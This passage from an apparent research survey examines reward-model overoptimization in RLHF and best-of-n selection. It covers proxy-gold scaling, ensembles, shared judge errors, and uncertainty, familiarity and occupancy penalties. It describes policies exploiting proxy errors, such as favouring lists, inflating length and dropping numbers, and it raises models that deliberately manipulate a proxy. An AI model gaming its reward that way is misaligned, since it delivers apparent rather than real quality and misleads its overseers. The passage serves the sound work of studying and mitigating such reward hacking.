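Larger proxies had a smaller β. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. The size of the language model mattered less. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence whether the model had 1.2 billion or 6 billion parameters.

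A KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence from the initial policy, but it did not improve the gold score, which depended only on that divergence. The penalty therefore worked like stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

They also calculate what would happen if developers collected new labels and retrained the proxy along the way. Suppose α and β stay the same in every round and the distances add up. Then k rounds of length d/k give

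k × (d/k) × (α − β ln(d/k)) = d(α − β ln d + β ln k),

which exceeds the result of a single round by βd ln k. This is a version of extending the known region in stages, but they did not run the experiment.

### How much optimization the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curves depend on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from a simple model. The true values of responses are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability p, and the chooser has M comparisons and a KL budget of K. The expected gain is then at most

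σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

The part with M follows from shrinkage. A response that appears in no comparison has a posterior mean equal to the prior mean, so choosing it brings no expected gain. M comparisons cover at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant, and the gain cannot exceed the gain from choosing the best of those.

With p = 1% and 30,000 comparisons, the data allow a gain of at most 3.6σ. Ten times as many comparisons raise this limit to only 4.2σ. The useful KL budget grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, which is consistent with the earlier result for quantilizers, whose KL divergence is ln(1/f).

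Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in performance. It describes why gains run out, but not why V falls. For the proxy they construct in their proof, the guaranteed gain levels off as K increases and never declines.

### Ensembles of reward models

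An ensemble is a group of reward models that score the same response. If they disagree, the chooser can lower the estimate. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models from the same pretrained network with different random seeds. They compared taking the mean score, taking the lowest score, and subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean.

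Suppose four models score a response 3 and the fifth scores it 8. The mean is 4, the lowest score is 3, and the mean minus half the variance is 2. If all five score it 8, all three methods return 8, whether or not that score is correct.

The tests used a gold model with 7 billion parameters and proxies with up to 1.3 billion. In some runs, Coste and colleagues reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among people. When best-of-n used the lowest score or the variance penalty, the gold score did not decline with up to 12,500 responses, even with the noisy labels. When it used the mean, the gold score declined if the labels were noisy. The final gold score was up to about 30% higher than with a single model when the labels were clean, and up to about 75% higher when they were noisy.

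Reinforcement learning was harder to control. Both cautious methods reduced the decline, but eliminated it only when Coste and colleagues added a small KL penalty (weight 0.01). With a single reward model, eliminating the decline took a weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered performance. When the policy optimized the mean score, the variance among the five models rose to two to three times its starting value, so their disagreement was a partial warning sign.

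Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested more varied ensembles on human preference data. They pretrained five networks separately and fine-tuned each five times. The 25 resulting models had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test data, with standard deviations of about one percentage point or less. But when picking the best of 16 summaries or 16 assistant replies, two models with different pretraining disagreed more than half the time. Their accuracy on ordinary data was therefore largely uninformative about how they would score the selected responses, as one would expect from the extrapolation argument.

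Ensembles of separately pretrained reward models did best. A summarization test with the largest proxies used a bigger reward model to compare the chosen summary with one from the original language model. The chosen summary won 85.3% of the time with single reward models, 87.3% with ensembles that shared their pretraining and 90% with separately pretrained ensembles. These searches were small, covering at most 64 responses. Reinforcement learning moved much further from the original model, and the bigger reward model's score still sometimes fell with separately pretrained ensembles, but only when they were made up of the smallest models.

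Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for failures that the whole ensemble rewarded. About 8% of the assistant replies in the preference data were lists, compared with about half of the model's replies after training. Training for quality doubled the length of summaries, and training for factual accuracy removed many of their numbers. Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately prevented none of this, because the members made similar errors. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles can estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate wrongly in the same direction.

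### Errors that every judge shares

The judges' scores alone cannot reveal an error that all the judges share. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove this by writing each judge's score as the true value V plus that judge's error. For any function h that varies from response to response and averages 0, adding h to V and subtracting it from every judge's error leaves all the scores unchanged. The same scores could therefore come from an excellent response or from a terrible one that every judge overrates, and only evidence from outside the ensemble can distinguish the two.

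Correlated errors also limit the benefit of adding judges. If each pair of judges has errors with a correlation of ρ, then J judges reduce the variance of the error as much as

J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent ones would. With ρ = 0.5, five judges are worth about 1.7, and no number of them is worth more than 2. In one of their audits, Afrin and Shihab estimate that four judges were worth about 1.5.

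They also compared six ways of using five judges to choose among 32 answers to school mathematics problems. The answer with the highest average score was correct for 10% of the 120 test problems, although about 37% had at least one correct answer among the 32. Using the lowest score or penalizing disagreement between judges was not clearly better than averaging. Using five judges instead of one improved the choice slightly and reduced the overestimate of the chosen answer considerably more. The language model solved only 3% of the problems on a single attempt, so the results may not carry over to stronger models.

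### Penalties for uncertain or unfamiliar responses

Other methods estimate uncertainty without training several complete reward models. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) approximates the posterior over a reward model's adjustable weights to estimate the uncertainty of each score. In best-of-n sampling, this reduced the decline in gold score and improved on both ensembles and a single best-fitting model. In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, it reached the highest gold score of the methods compared. But such a posterior can still understate uncertainty far from the data if all the plausible weights extrapolate the same way.

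The variance penalty can be derived from pessimism about the reward distribution. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) replaces the single score with a probability distribution over rewards and includes a version that guards against errors in that distribution. In this version, an adversary may substitute a worse distribution, but each unit of KL divergence from the original adds a penalty of τ to the score. If the reward is normal with mean m and variance v, the adversary's best choice lowers the mean to m − v/τ and adds a penalty of v/(2τ), so the cautious score is m − v/(2τ). This is the mean minus a multiple of the variance, as in Coste and colleagues' method. The choice of τ limits how well it protects against an underestimated variance.

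*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) penalizes responses for their distance from ordinary ones. The derivation treats the reward as a weighted sum of features. If the weights are slightly wrong, the error on any response is at most the typical error on ordinary responses multiplied by the number of standard deviations between its features and theirs. A response five standard deviations away could have up to five times the typical error.

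That limit depends on the true reward being a weighted sum of the same features. In the example with the break, U/2 predicts the average value at each score with a typical error of only 0.04 across all ordinary options. The best of a million options is about 4.9 standard deviations above the mean, so the formula would limit the error there to about 0.2, but the actual error is 13.4.

The clearest recent test used correct answers as the target, so it did not need a gold model. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, trained a second network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical responses. They expected it to do this badly on unusual responses, so they subtracted a multiple of its error from the reward. The second network saw only responses to school mathematics problems (GSM8K), but they also tested the method on harder mathematics (MATH-500) and on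 a varied set of reasoning problems (BigBench-Hard). The percentages of correct answers, first at the best n and then at n = 512, were:

| Chosen by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 → 71.5 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 17.3 → 1.7 |
| Reward model with penalty | 82.6 → 81.1 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 18.5 → 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 → 80.3 | 13.6 → 11.9 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

Yu and colleagues write that accuracy on GSM8K improved steadily with n under the penalty, but their figures show it falling 1.5 points from its peak. The penalty removed most of the decline on GSM8K, about half on BigBench-Hard, and less than a quarter on MATH-500. On the two harder tests, choosing the most familiar response and ignoring the reward model worked better than combining familiarity with the reward model's score, so the reward model's preferences were evidently doing more harm than good.

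How well the penalty worked also depended on how the second network measured familiarity. Accuracy on GSM8K at n = 512 was 81.0% when that network learned to reproduce the reward model's own features, but at most 74.9% when it learned to reproduce the features of a random network. Reproducing those features more accurately did not help, because a better network could also reproduce the features of unusual responses.

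In one case, the reward model ranked a wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. In another, the penalty moved a correct answer from 976th to first. The wrong answer did not follow the required format, and Yu and colleagues think this is probably why the penalty lowered its rank. Some of the improvement may therefore come from penalizing unusual formatting. If so, the penalty would also lower the rank of a correct answer in an unusual format.

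*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) applies pessimism to the distribution of selected responses instead of to their individual scores. According to Yu and colleagues, the method's accuracy does not fall as n grows, but it struggles to beat ordinary best-of-n with a well-chosen n. Its main benefit is therefore that the chooser does not have to find that n.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes true reward as inevitably rising and then falling under a broad class of selection methods, including best-of-n. This pattern must also depend on the proxy, because V keeps rising in the normal model. The paper proposes an algorithm that adjusts the strength of selection to stop near the peak, which avoids the decline but doesn't make stronger optimization useful. In experiments, the algorithm achieved a better balance between reward and departure from the original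 model.

### Limits on the states a policy visits

A policy that makes many decisions in a row can change each one slightly and still end up in very different situations. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) therefore limits the change in how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there. It measures this change by χ² divergence, the average of (ratio − 1)² under the trusted policy, where the ratio is the new policy's frequency divided by the trusted policy's.

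Squaring the ratio makes the χ² divergence much larger than the KL divergence when a policy makes rare events far more likely. The policy that exploited heavy-tailed errors in the earlier example had a KL divergence of about 0.02, but its χ² divergence would be about a million.

The method assumes that U and V have a known correlation r under the trusted policy. Measure both in standard deviations from their averages there, and write U as rV plus a remainder. The remainder has mean 0 and variance 1 − r², so moving to a new policy can raise its average by at most √(1 − r²) × √χ². It follows that

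gain in V ≥ (gain in U − √(1 − r²) × √χ²)/r.

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which builds on this work, gives the corresponding penalty strength as √(1 − r²) times the standard deviation of U, so the penalty is stronger when the proxy is less correlated with the target.

The inequality holds however U and V are related at high scores, but it justifies very little optimization. In the example with the break, r is about 0.71. For a random choice from the top half of options, the inequality guarantees a gain in V of about 0.13, while the actual gain is 0.56. For a random choice from the top tenth, it guarantees no gain.

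A sample can also give the wrong r. If options above 6 were worth −10,000 instead of −10, the true r would be below 0.01, but 99% of samples of 1,000 options would contain none of them and would still give an r of about 0.71.

In several environments designed to study reward hacking, penalties on visited states gave higher true reward than the usual penalties on individual actions. The χ² version often did better than KL and was less sensitive to the strength of the penalty. The true rewards in these environments are known, so the comparison is more direct than one based on a gold model. But this also lets researchers compare penalty strengths by true reward, which a developer without access to V cannot do.

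### The gold model is itself a proxy

A gold model makes experiments affordable by replacing what people want with another network's score. Gao and colleagues note that their setup leaves out any mismatch between labels and what people intend, as when labelers choose something that only appears to be what they want. Their reward models also all had the same architecture. If a proxy and its gold model overrate the same responses, the shared error will look like success in the results.

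Changing the judge can change the result. Eisenstein and colleagues used a main judge trained on the same preference data as the proxies. With a second judge that was not trained on that data, they found more cases in which further reinforcement learning made the responses worse. Afrin and Shihab compared two outside judges from different model families. The judges' rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where a method could look better or worse depending on which judge stood in for V.

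The searches were also too small to rule out rare failures. A search of 512 responses, as in Yu and colleagues' tests, would go past a break as rare as the one at U = 6 only about 0.6% of the time, which would hardly affect the average. Coste and colleagues' largest search would go past it about 13% of the time, and Gao and colleagues' search of 60,000 about 48%. Reinforcement learning can reach much higher KL divergences, but Gao and colleagues found that it uses far more divergence than best-of-n for the same effect, so divergences from the two methods are not comparable.

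Gao and colleagues add that their models were not capable enough to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and they warn that their curves may not hold for models that are.
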